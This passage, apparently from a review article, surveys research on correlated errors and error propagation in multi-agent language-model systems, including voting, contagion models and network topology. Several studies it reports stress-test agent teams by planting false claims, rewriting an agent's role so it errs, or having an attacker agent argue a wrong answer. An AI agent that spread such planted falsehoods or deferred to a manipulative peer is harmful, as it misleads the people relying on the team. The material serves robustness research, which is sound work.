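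The formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies, which differs from how often the majority is wrong. A blurred price list might raise every agent's error rate from 5% to 40%. This would make the agents' errors correlated, but a large enough group would still vote for the right price. If the list instead has a misprint that misleads most agents, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. *Odds Law* proves more generally that correlation only increases the number of votes needed to reach the right answer, unless some situations push most of the group towards the wrong one. In those situations, no number of votes can correct the error.

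### How often models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies may not give a team independent votes, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. In one collection of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. In another collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

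Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Comparing more accurate models with each other may therefore be a less effective way to find their remaining mistakes. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

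Random choice is a low bar for comparison, because exam writers try to make wrong options tempting, and two people who had never met might fall for the same one. The figures therefore don't prove that shared training causes the overlap. For an orchestrator that counts votes, though, the cause matters less than the overlap.

The overlap also affects models that check other models' answers. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

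*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them, but voting could not identify which one. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the shortfall to these correlated errors, though some of it may come from giving weak models the same vote as the best one.

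Errors in forecasts seem to be correlated as well. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

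Copies of one model are usually even more alike. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether evidence supports a claim, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, whether a program works, and whether an answer is true or a common misconception. They assumed that each vote depends on a hidden score, which is partly shared with other voters and partly individual, and estimated how closely the hidden scores of two voters move together. (This "latent" correlation is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves, so it shouldn't go into the formula for effective votes.)

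Repeated samples from one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. A majority vote over three samples reduced the average loss, a weighted measure of wrong decisions, by only 0.001. Open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.58 on items they should have approved and 0.60 on items they should have rejected.

Li and Hai also derive how much error remains when the number of voters grows without limit. If each voter is right with probability p, above one half, and the latent correlation is ρ, the majority is wrong with probability

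Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal bell curve. For voters that are right 90% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, the result is about 4.9%. An unlimited number of such models would thus only halve the error rate of one, much like the agents that share a draw half the time.

Other researchers also found little variety in repeated runs. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models voted on behalf of people. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of people, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one did not measurably reduce errors for the group of voters the models represented worst. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested voting among the answers to three identical requests on legal documents. Across four models, voting changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage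 points. Voting can correct an occasional mistake, but it can also discard the only correct answer.

Varying the instructions did not reliably help in two studies. *Model Capability Dominates* gave different attempts different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, in the hope that they would fail on different problems. It concludes that the idea is intuitive but wrong, and that the model's capability matters far more. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, varied requests gained 0.19 to 1.11 points on 30 items, but this benefit was not confirmed on a further 93 items.

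Changing the voting rule can be more useful than adding voters. Suppose three agents decide whether legal's reply counts as approval. A wrong "yes" sends an unapproved report to the board, while a wrong "no" only causes a delay, so the orchestrator should require all three to agree, even though it will sometimes wait unnecessarily. Li and Hai chose the number of votes required according to how harmful each kind of mistake was, which reduced the average loss from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50. Taking the correlations into account reduced it further to 50.77, so most of the improvement came from considering the harm of each mistake.

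### A million steps without an error

Nevertheless, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one mistake in every thousand moves would make more than a thousand mistakes, and a single one would spoil the solution.

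The team gave each move to a separate agent. The agent received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Several copies of the same model answered each time, and the system accepted the first answer to lead every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, which is again the worst case, the system accepts the right answer with probability

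p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

An error rate of one in a thousand gives these results for the whole puzzle:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 1 million | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

With a required lead of three, gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, completed the puzzle without an error. The cost of a task with s steps grows in proportion to s × ln(s), because the required lead increases only slowly with the task's length. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves given to each agent, since two long answers rarely match exactly.

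All the voters were copies of one model, so voting would help less if they tended to make the same errors. Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move went wrong both times. At an error rate of one in a thousand, about five moves would have gone wrong both times if half the errors had been shared. The model had been told the strategy and probably just slipped occasionally in applying it, so another attempt usually went right. But a model that has learned a common misconception will probably repeat it on every attempt.

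Even here, agents sometimes made the same error. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. The team discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This reduced the number of moves for which the first two votes were both wrong.

The approach works if someone can divide the task into small steps in advance, the correct answer at every step is more likely than any wrong one, and the system can tell when two answers are the same. Meyerson and colleagues tested how well agents carry out a strategy, not whether they can find one.

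A puzzle that looks similar can still fail these conditions. *LEAD* (2026) applied step-by-step voting to Checkers Jumping, in which two sets of pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping. Even with 32 votes from o4-mini at each step, performance hit a limit. The model usually chose the right move but could not reliably work out the resulting position, and voting could not make up for that weakness.

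In the supplier team, reading a price from a list meets the conditions quite well, but writing the report doesn't, because no two drafts would match word for word. Voting also doesn't protect against a distorted goal, because agents that share a wrong instruction may all agree.

### What "amplification" measures

Researchers use "amplification" for at least three different quantities:

- **A ratio of task failures.** If a single agent fails 20% of its tasks and a team fails 30%, the team amplifies failure by a factor of 1.5.
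- **Extra work in execution traces.** A trace is the log of an agent's steps and messages. This measure estimates how much additional computation results from failures of coordination.
- **A change in the content of answers.** Here, researchers compare an agent's output with what it would have been without the error, or with the output of an earlier agent.

A team can score high on one of these and low on another. If two agents argue at length about a false price and then correct it, the trace shows extra work but the task succeeds. The hallucination score in Jamshidi and colleagues' *Hallucination Cascade* is a content measure.

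Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) use both of the first two measures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, covering nine models and six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They kept the tools and instructions the same and gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets, so each agent in a larger team had a smaller share. Their claim that independent agents amplify errors seventeenfold comes from the trace-level factors.

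| Kind of team | How the agents combine their work | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | They work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | They debate with one another | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs them, and they also exchange messages | 5.1 |
| Centralized | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results | 4.4 |

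A single agent scores 1.0 by definition. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the ratio of task failures at only about 1.1 to 1.3, so the 17.2 does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. That would be impossible, because single agents already failed more than half of their tasks on average. The average success rates listed for each kind of team give a failure ratio of 1.18 for independent agents and close to 1 for the other three. Measured by the rate of factual errors, independent agents were 4.6% worse than single agents, while the teams with debate or an orchestrator were 22.7% better on average.

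The independent teams also didn't vote, and nothing else in their design let a correct answer override a wrong one. The 17.2 figure is therefore weak evidence of how agents perform when they work separately and then vote.

The trace-level factor was a poor predictor of performance. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a system's success from its model's capability, the task and several measures of coordination. With the other measures included, the factor had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.658, where the usual threshold is below 0.05). Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between teams better than how errors spread.

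People often leave out this result when they quote the 17.2, but it doesn't prove that propagation is harmless. The factor has one fixed value for each kind of team across all six benchmarks, so the equation had only five different values, counting the single agent's. The other coordination measures are fixed in the same way, so their effects are hard to separate. There was also some sign that a higher factor went with worse performance on tasks that a single agent already did well (p = 0.022), but this did not survive a correction for testing many predictors.

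The benchmark results vary too much for a single factor to summarise them. This table gives the success rates of the teams with the highest and lowest trace-level factors, as relative differences from a single agent's.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Independent team (17.2) | Centralized team (4.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
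| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

The centralized team did better than the independent one on five of the six benchmarks, so checking results probably helps. But independent agents beat a single agent by 57% on financial research, despite an error amplification factor of 17.2. Three agents could separately study a company's filings, news and operations, and the benefit of this wider coverage evidently outweighed any errors they passed on.

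Teams did badly at Minecraft planning for a different reason. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was necessary, and used much of its budget on messages. A team can therefore do much worse than a single agent even when no false statement spreads through it.

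The study's most reliable finding is that adding agents tended to bring little benefit or make results worse once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%, but individual changes ranged from −70.0% to +80.8%.

### Predicting a team's response from its agents

Comparing success rates can't show where an error grew or died out. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict this from the behaviour of individual agents. Its method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), uses the third meaning of amplification, a change in content. It works in four steps.

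1. **Run each task twice.** The runs are identical except that one contains a planted error, such as a wrong date in a document.
2. **Measure the changes.** Another model, called the observer, compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output differ, from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, faithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task.
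3. **Estimate each agent's response.** One set of numbers describes how changes in earlier agents' outputs combine to change this agent's input. Another describes how the agent turns a changed input into a changed output.
4. **Combine the responses.** Starting from the planted error, the method calculates the change in the first agent's output, uses this to predict the next agent's input, and continues to the final answer.

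In a simple case with a single score, a researcher sends its output directly to a writer. A planted error changes the researcher's input by 0.8, and the researcher's output changes by half as much, or 0.4. Other material in the writer's input dilutes this to 0.36. If the writer also halves the change, the final report changes by 0.18, so each agent has damped the error. If the error can also reach the writer by another route, the method adds the effects of both routes.

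With four scores and many agents, the numbers become matrices, and the prediction for the final answer is

ŷ = C(I + W + W² + … + W^L)MBz.

Here, z is the change caused by the planted error, B describes how it enters the agents' inputs, and M contains the agents' responses. Each multiplication by W carries the changes one hop further and applies the next agent's response, up to L hops, the length of the longest route. I is the identity matrix, which leaves the changes as they are, and C picks out the final answer. If the agents repeat their work in a loop, each turn counts as a separate agent, so the sum always ends.

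The same arithmetic shows when an error would cascade. If every agent in a chain of five increased the change by 20%, the final change would be about 2.5 times the original. If every agent reduced it by 20%, only about a third would remain. Error growth therefore needs to be measured for each team, and some agents may increase errors while others reduce them. The scores stop at 1, so a change can't grow forever.

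Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on new questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which each answer requires facts from several documents. They used three Qwen models and six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. The predicted and measured responses had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 means that the method put all the test conditions in the right order. A simpler method, which related the planted error to the final answer and ignored the agents in between, had correlations of 0.36 to 0.58.

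REPA was less good at predicting the size of a response. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. In a wider test on ten subjects, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The observer scored these runs with some information about the planted errors, which it was told to ignore, so the scoring was not fully blind. The response score is not a probability of failure, because a large change in content doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer.

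For that reason, the researchers measured accuracy separately. In some runs, they gave the same error to every agent that read the shared input, a setup they call common exposure. In others, they put the error into just one agent's input. Averaged over the six workflows, common exposure reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error at one agent reduced it by about 2 to 4 points.

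The large losses under common exposure don't require a cascade. If all the agents read a price list that gives Birch's price as $36, they can agree on $36 without passing the error to one another. A vote or a debate won't help much, because no agent has seen the correct price, $63. This is like the shared draw, except that it happens every time. The size of the loss still depended on the workflow. With Qwen2.5-14B, the middle-sized of the three models, common exposure reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop.

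Most of the damage from an error disappeared when only one agent received it and the others had the correct input, which is evidence that small errors don't always cascade. If every agent passed on or enlarged the errors it received, it would matter much less whether an error began at one agent or at all of them. A test that makes a whole team fail by planting an error in a shared document may show only that the agents read the same document.

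Still, when a team answers only 36% of questions correctly, a loss of three points is not negligible, because it removes about one correct answer in twelve. The experiments also cover only one family of models, with fixed workflows and short questions. In a long job, later agents may build on an error until it is hard to recognise, as happened in Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline. An average over six workflows can also hide an agent whose position matters much more than the others', such as an orchestrator that writes to every agent and can expose them all to the same mistake.

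## How the shape of a network governs the spread of an error

Suppose one agent in a team of five adopts the false price of $36 for Birch. Whether the other four adopt it depends partly on which of them read that agent's output, and on which agents read theirs. Xie and colleagues model the spread of an error between agents much as epidemiologists model the spread of an infection between people.

### A model of contagion

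The model follows a single false claim from round to round. Agent i adopts the claim in round t with probability sᵢ(t), and two rates control how this probability changes. The transmission rate β is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim causes a given reader of its output to adopt it in the next round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim during a round because it corrects itself, checks a source or leaves the claim out.

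Agent j fails to pass the error to agent i with probability 1 − βsⱼ(t). The model treats these attempts as independent, so the chance that all of them fail is the product of these terms over every agent whose output i receives. The update equation is

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))].

The first part covers an agent that already had the error and kept it. The second covers an agent that did not have the error and picked it up from at least one other agent. With β = 0.2, a writer that reads one agent with the $36 price has a 20% chance of adopting it. The chance is 36% if the writer reads two such agents and 59% if it reads four.

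While the error is still rare, an agent will seldom receive it from two others at once, so the separate chances can simply be added up. In the long run, each round then multiplies the amount of error in the network by about

(1 − δ) + βρ(A).

A is the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever one agent's output reaches another and a 0 everywhere else. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The error grows if this factor is above 1, which means that

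βρ(A) > δ.

Suppose some agents in a network hold tokens. In each round, every agent gives a copy of each token it holds to every agent that reads its output, then discards the originals. The spectral radius is the average factor by which the number of tokens grows per round in the long run. In a mesh of five agents, every token becomes four each round, so the radius is 4. In a star of five, a token at the hub becomes four, but each worker passes its tokens only to the hub. The number of tokens therefore quadruples every two rounds, and the radius is 2. In a two-way chain of five, the agents in the middle have two readers and those at the ends have one, which gives a radius of about 1.73.

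With β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the four networks compare as follows:

| Network of five agents | Spectral radius | βρ(A) | Long-run growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two-way chain | 1.73 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Star | 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.80 | 1.30 |

Only the mesh amplifies the error, because βρ(A) exceeds 0.5 only there. Even in the mesh, growth slows as more agents adopt the error, since an agent that already has it can't adopt it again. In the full equation, the spread levels off when each agent has about a 31% chance of holding the error in any given round, so amplification doesn't mean that the error takes over the whole team.

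### Reach without growth

The one-way chain shows a limit of using the threshold as a safety test. Its spectral radius is 0 because every token eventually falls off the end, and the same is true of any network without loops, however many arrows it contains. But if β were 1 and δ were 0, an error at the first of five agents would spread to all five in four rounds. The threshold condition concerns whether an error can keep growing by circulating, not how far it can travel.

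An error can also grow at first in a network that is below the threshold. If it starts at the hub of the star in the table, the expected number of agents holding it rises from 1 to 1.3 in the first round, then falls to 1.05 in the second and 0.83 in the third. If it starts at a worker, the number falls to 0.7 in the first round. Many jobs end after a few rounds, so this early phase can matter more than the long-run factor.

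Xie and colleagues tested the model by planting a random codeword in teams of five agents and counting an agent as infected if its output contained the codeword. They ran each topology 20 times for five rounds. In the one-way chain, the average share of infected agents reached 92%, even though the chain's radius is 0. The model's curves closely matched the observed ones, but the match is weak evidence for the model because each fit adjusted two parameters, β and δ, to four data points. The fits also started every simulated agent at the same level of infection, so they don't show whether the error's position matters. Agents may also copy a meaningless codeword more readily than they would adopt a claim that conflicts with their other information.

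The fitted values suggest that the threshold does little to separate one looped network from another. Recovery rates were between 0 and 0.025, so almost any transmission would have been enough for an error to grow in a network with loops. The transmission rate also changed with the topology, from 0.67 in the star to 0.37 in the mesh. Multiplying these rates by the radii of 2 and 4 gives 1.34 and 1.48, so the two networks differ much less than their radii do. This may be because each message has less influence when an agent reads many of them. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

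*Contagion Networks* (2026) replaces the matrix's zeros and ones with estimates of how strongly each agent influences each of the others. For three fully connected agents, it reports a spectral radius of 1.391, above the level of 1 at which its model predicts a cascade. However, the average influence of one agent on another was only between 0.14 and 0.30. With three agents, influences of that size can't by themselves produce a radius above about 0.61, so most of the 1.391 presumably comes from each agent's tendency to keep its own view. The agents in this experiment also spread a preference for certain kinds of answer rather than a false fact.

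A more serious gap in Xie and colleagues' model is that correct messages have no effect. A writer that reads "$36" from one agent and "$63" from three others has the same 20% chance of adopting the error as a writer that reads only "$36". An extra link can therefore only help the error spread. In a real team, the same link may carry a correction, which is probably the main reason experiments don't always find that dense networks do worse.

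### Hubs and leaves

To study accidental errors, Xie and colleagues tested teams of three or four agents built with six popular frameworks. In each team, they planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end.

| Framework | Topology | Agents | Final share of agents with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
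| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

The network's shape affected the timing of the spread more than the outcome. In the chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In the stars, it passed straight to the workers once the hub had adopted it, and in the meshes it reached every agent within three steps. Several teams included a reviewer, but the reviewers did not reliably stop the error.

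The results are less alarming than they look, because the experimenters put the notice in the first agent's system prompt, which models are trained to follow. The first agent was therefore very likely to adopt the error. The test shows what happens after an agent has firmly adopted an error, not how often agents adopt ordinary mistakes. In the paper's separate attack tests, a bare false claim in an ordinary message rarely reached the final result.

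In the two star-shaped frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, an error's spread depended heavily on where it began. An error that began at the hub reached 100% in both, while one that began at a worker reached 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The hub's error goes directly to every worker, but a worker's error can spread only if the hub adopts it.

The contagion model predicts the direction of this gap but not its size. For a star of four agents, it gives an error at the hub about 1.7 times the early weight of an error at a leaf, but the measured rates differed by factors of 6 and 10. One reason may be that the model uses the same β in both directions, although the hub influences workers more strongly than they influence it. A worker receives the hub's message as an instruction, but the hub can ignore what a worker returns.

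The leaf figures are also oddly low. One worker is a quarter of a four-agent team, so if these rates count agents the way the main test does, even the worker that received the notice often didn't adopt it. In LangGraph, a supervisor chooses which worker acts next, so a worker that is never chosen can't pass anything on.

Being a leaf therefore gives only limited protection against spreading an error. The hub can stop a worker's error only if it has some reason to doubt the worker's report. In the supplier team, the researcher is a leaf, but the orchestrator has no other source for Birch's price. If the researcher reports $36, the orchestrator will probably pass it on.

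Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found a smaller difference of the same kind. They rewrote one agent's role description so that the agent would make subtle mistakes. In MetaGPT, the programming score was 22.0 when the faulty agent was the product manager, who directs the others' work, and 26.8 when it was the programmer. In Camel, the score was 25.3 when the faulty agent was the one that gives instructions and 29.3 when it was the one that carries them out.

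A hub spreads correct information as effectively as it spreads errors. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports that, in networks agents had formed themselves, true statements spread when the reliable agents were central, and hallucinations spread when they were not. It may therefore be better to put the most reliable model at the hub than to remove the hub.

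### Why late corrections are harder

If someone notices the $36 misprint as soon as the researcher reports it, the correction takes one line. Once the team has built its recommendation on that price, correcting only the unit price makes the report contradict itself, and an agent that compares the new figure with everything else may decide that the correction is wrong. Xie and colleagues call this growing resistance to correction consensus inertia. In their account, an early error becomes the assumptions, code structure and evaluation criteria that later steps rely on.

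Their experiment gives only limited support for this. They intervened at different steps of a workflow and counted how many rounds already contained the error. The count was 1.0 at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. An error left for longer almost inevitably affects more rounds, so these figures show that later repairs have more to fix, but not that they are more likely to fail. Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline is better evidence, since the model detected a smaller share of the errors at the last stage than at the first. In the contagion model, this would mean that δ shrinks as the work goes on, but the equation keeps it constant.

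More discussion doesn't necessarily correct an error. When Huang and colleagues injected errors into Camel's programming conversations, the conversations that ended in working code lasted 8.9 rounds on average, and those that ended in faulty code lasted 11.6. The agents may have spent longer on harder problems, but the extra rounds still didn't produce working code.

### Enough links for accuracy, few enough for safety

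If links carry both errors and corrections, a network may need enough links to spread corrections but few enough to limit the spread of errors. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, work out when a network can meet both requirements.

The lower limit comes from majority voting. Suppose each agent has its own opinion, hears each neighbour's opinion and adopts the majority view. If every opinion is independently right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right at least 90% of the time.

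The upper limit comes from contagion. In this model, an agent that receives a false claim may adopt it and pass it on, or reject it. Agents that have adopted it can later correct themselves. An error tends to grow from a small start if

qτρ(A) > 1.

Here q is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after receiving it, and τ is the total exposure that one adopter causes over each link before correcting itself. The condition is nearly the same as Xie and colleagues' βρ(A) > δ, with qτ in place of β/δ. If every agent has k neighbours, ρ(A) equals k.

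Niu and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with 32 agents and τ = 0.12. The result depends on how easily the agents adopt errors.

| Chance of adoption after exposure (q) | Neighbours needed for 90% accuracy | Neighbours allowed before errors grow | Suitable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | at least 16 | any number up to 31 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | at least 16 | fewer than 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | at least 16 | fewer than 12.5 | none |

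In the last case, no arrangement of the links can satisfy both requirements, so the developer would have to make the agents more accurate or less credulous. The lower limit is optimistic, though, because it assumes that the agents err independently.

The upper limit depends on the table's assumption that an agent with more neighbours spreads more of the error in total. If each agent instead has a fixed number of messages to divide among its readers, adding readers weakens every link, and the threshold no longer depends on the shape of the network. For example, if an agent can send ten messages during a job, its error has the same early growth factor in the model whether it sends one message to each of ten agents or five to each of two.

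The network's shape can still affect how likely an outbreak is. Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations and counted an outbreak when at least 7 of the 32 agents adopted the error. With q = 2/3 and a fixed budget, the chance of an outbreak varied between 16% and 28% as they changed the number of neighbours, although the predicted growth factor was always 1.2.

They also tested six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. One agent started with a false answer, and its neighbours had to decide whether to accept it. When each agent had two, four or five neighbours, an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours, respectively, accepted it directly. On 12 of the questions, they let the error spread until it stopped. It reached 20% of the other agents when each had two neighbours, and 33% when each had four or five.

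These results follow almost entirely from the design. The prompt gave each agent a reliability score for its own source, from 0.74 to 0.90, and a score of 0.80 for the false report. In all 420 decisions, the model followed whichever score was higher. Only two of the six sources scored below 0.80, so a third of the exposed agents accepted the error regardless of the network's shape. The test confirms that more neighbours mean more exposures, but it provides little evidence about how easily a model adopts an error when it isn't given such scores.

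In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested less scripted behaviour in a team of six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles. They took 500 exam questions that the team had answered correctly and made one agent give a wrong answer. They measured how often the team's final answer changed, starting with the densest network and removing links until only a chain was left. The error changed the team's answer most often in the densest network, and its effect was up to 19% smaller in the chain.

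The researchers also gave one agent the correct answers to another 500 questions that the team of agents had got wrong. This helped least in the chain, and the effect was 10.5% greater in the densest network. The links that spread errors also spread correct answers, and the team was most accurate at a moderate density.

The study's measure divides each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links. This lowers the scores of dense networks, so the finding that errors spread more in them is probably stronger than the 19% suggests. The spectral threshold can't explain the finding, because none of these networks had loops, so their spectral radius was 0. The number of routes an error can take is a better explanation. In the densest six-agent network without loops, there are 16 routes from the first agent to the last, while in a chain there is only one.

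Moderate density had only a small advantage in a later test with GPT-4o on six benchmarks. Randomly connected networks averaged 85.3%, chains 84.5% and complete networks 82.2%. The best density may differ between teams, since it depends on how often a team's agents are right and how easily they mislead one another.

### Why studies rank the same structures differently

Huang and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the case for chains. They compared six existing systems, two for each of three structures. In linear systems, agents pass work in one direction; in flat systems, they exchange messages as equals; and hierarchical systems combine the two. One agent in each system either had its role description rewritten or had errors inserted into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences. Across programming, mathematics, translation and the evaluation of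 texts, the hierarchical systems lost 5.5% of their performance, the flat ones 10.5% and the linear ones 23.7%. (The paper's conclusion instead gives losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems under the two methods, so the exact size of their advantage is uncertain.)

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six GPT-4o-mini agents connected in networks of different shapes. One agent defended a wrong answer through ten rounds, and the researchers measured the accuracy of the other five. On 153 factual statements, the chain did best and the star did worst. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 84.2% in the chain, from 94.1% to 80.4% in the complete network and from 95.0% to 66.8% in the star. On 113 mathematical problems, the complete network did best and the tree did worst, but they differed by at most three percentage points, or about three problems.

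Chataigner and colleagues found the opposite for chains. When they planted biased answers, later decisions changed most in chains and cycles (chains whose last agent connects back to the first) and less in meshes and fully connected networks.

| Study | Planted error | Models | What the researchers measured | Least affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Mistakes by one agent, usually one doing the work rather than directing it | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | Final task score | Hierarchical | Linear |
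| Yu, Wang and colleagues, factual questions | A wrong answer that one agent defends in every round | GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy of the other agents | Chain | Star |
| Shen, Liu and colleagues | A wrong answer from one agent, with results averaged over positions | GPT-3.5 | Changes in the final answer | Chain | Densest network |
| Chataigner and colleagues | Biased answers in chosen rounds and positions | Qwen and Gemma | Changes in decisions | Fully connected and mesh | Chain and cycle |

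Much of the disagreement comes from where the error entered. The centrality scores in *NetSafe* match an attacker at the end of the chain but at the hub of the star and the root of the tree. The attacker could therefore speak directly to only one agent in the chain but to all five in the star. The scores also imply that the outer agents of the "star" were linked in a ring, so each read the attacker and two normal agents. In the complete network, each normal agent read the attacker and four other normal agents, which may explain why that network did better than the star despite having more links. The paper concludes that lower connectivity is safer, but its results may mainly show that an attacker does more damage at a hub.

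In Huang and colleagues' main test, by contrast, the faulty agent in the hierarchical systems was never at the top. In one system, two agents debated and a third judged. The faulty agent was a debater, so the judge always had another answer to the same question. In the linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the only version of the code, and the later agents had to repair it or accept it. The advantage may therefore come from having a second answer rather than from hierarchy. The supplier team is also a hierarchy, but its orchestrator gets each price from a single researcher, so it would not have this protection.

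*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) supports this explanation with a different kind of fault. When messages between agents failed, for example by never arriving, a flat structure generally did better than a sequential or hierarchical one because it gave evidence an extra route to the agents that needed it. The advantage was small if the fault occurred before the evidence reached that route, because the route then couldn't supply what had been lost.

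How far an error spreads also depends on the kind of error. The attacker in *NetSafe* kept producing new arguments. In one case, it insisted that "energy cannot be created or destroyed" was a false account of the first law of thermodynamics because it omits that energy can change form. By the fourth round, a normal agent had changed its answer from true to false. When the attacker defended stereotypes, the normal agents' accuracy stayed above 99% in every topology, presumably because the model had already been trained to reject stereotypes.

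Yet another structure works better against small random errors. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) found that these errors built up about twice as much in a chain as in a star or mesh that averaged the outputs of four agents. Averaging four independent errors halves their typical size because they partly cancel.

An injected error sometimes improves the result. Huang and colleagues describe a program that already contained a mistake when they added a more obvious one. Another agent noticed the new mistake and asked for a correction, and the revision fixed both. An obvious error may therefore do less harm than a subtle one, whatever the network's shape.

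The choice of model can also reverse a ranking of topologies. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) tested how teams respond to harmful tasks. For Qwen3-VL, the star was the riskiest topology, with a harm rate of 37% compared with 20% to 21% for the chain and the mesh. For Llama 70B, the mesh was the riskiest, at 36%. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 3% in any topology, so changing the topology could do little to reduce its risk. The four studies in the table also used agents from different model families, and a network that protects credulous agents may not help sceptical ones.

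Whether an error changes the final result depends on how the network combines the agents' answers, as well as on how many agents the error reaches. Chataigner and colleagues found that combining answers often kept changes in individual decisions from affecting the result. If two of five agents switch to the wrong supplier, a majority vote still picks the right one. In a chain where the last agent decides, the result changes if that agent alone switches. Some of the models they tested changed decisions without moving towards the planted bias, and others moved away from it, so a count of changed decisions doesn't show how many agents adopted the error.

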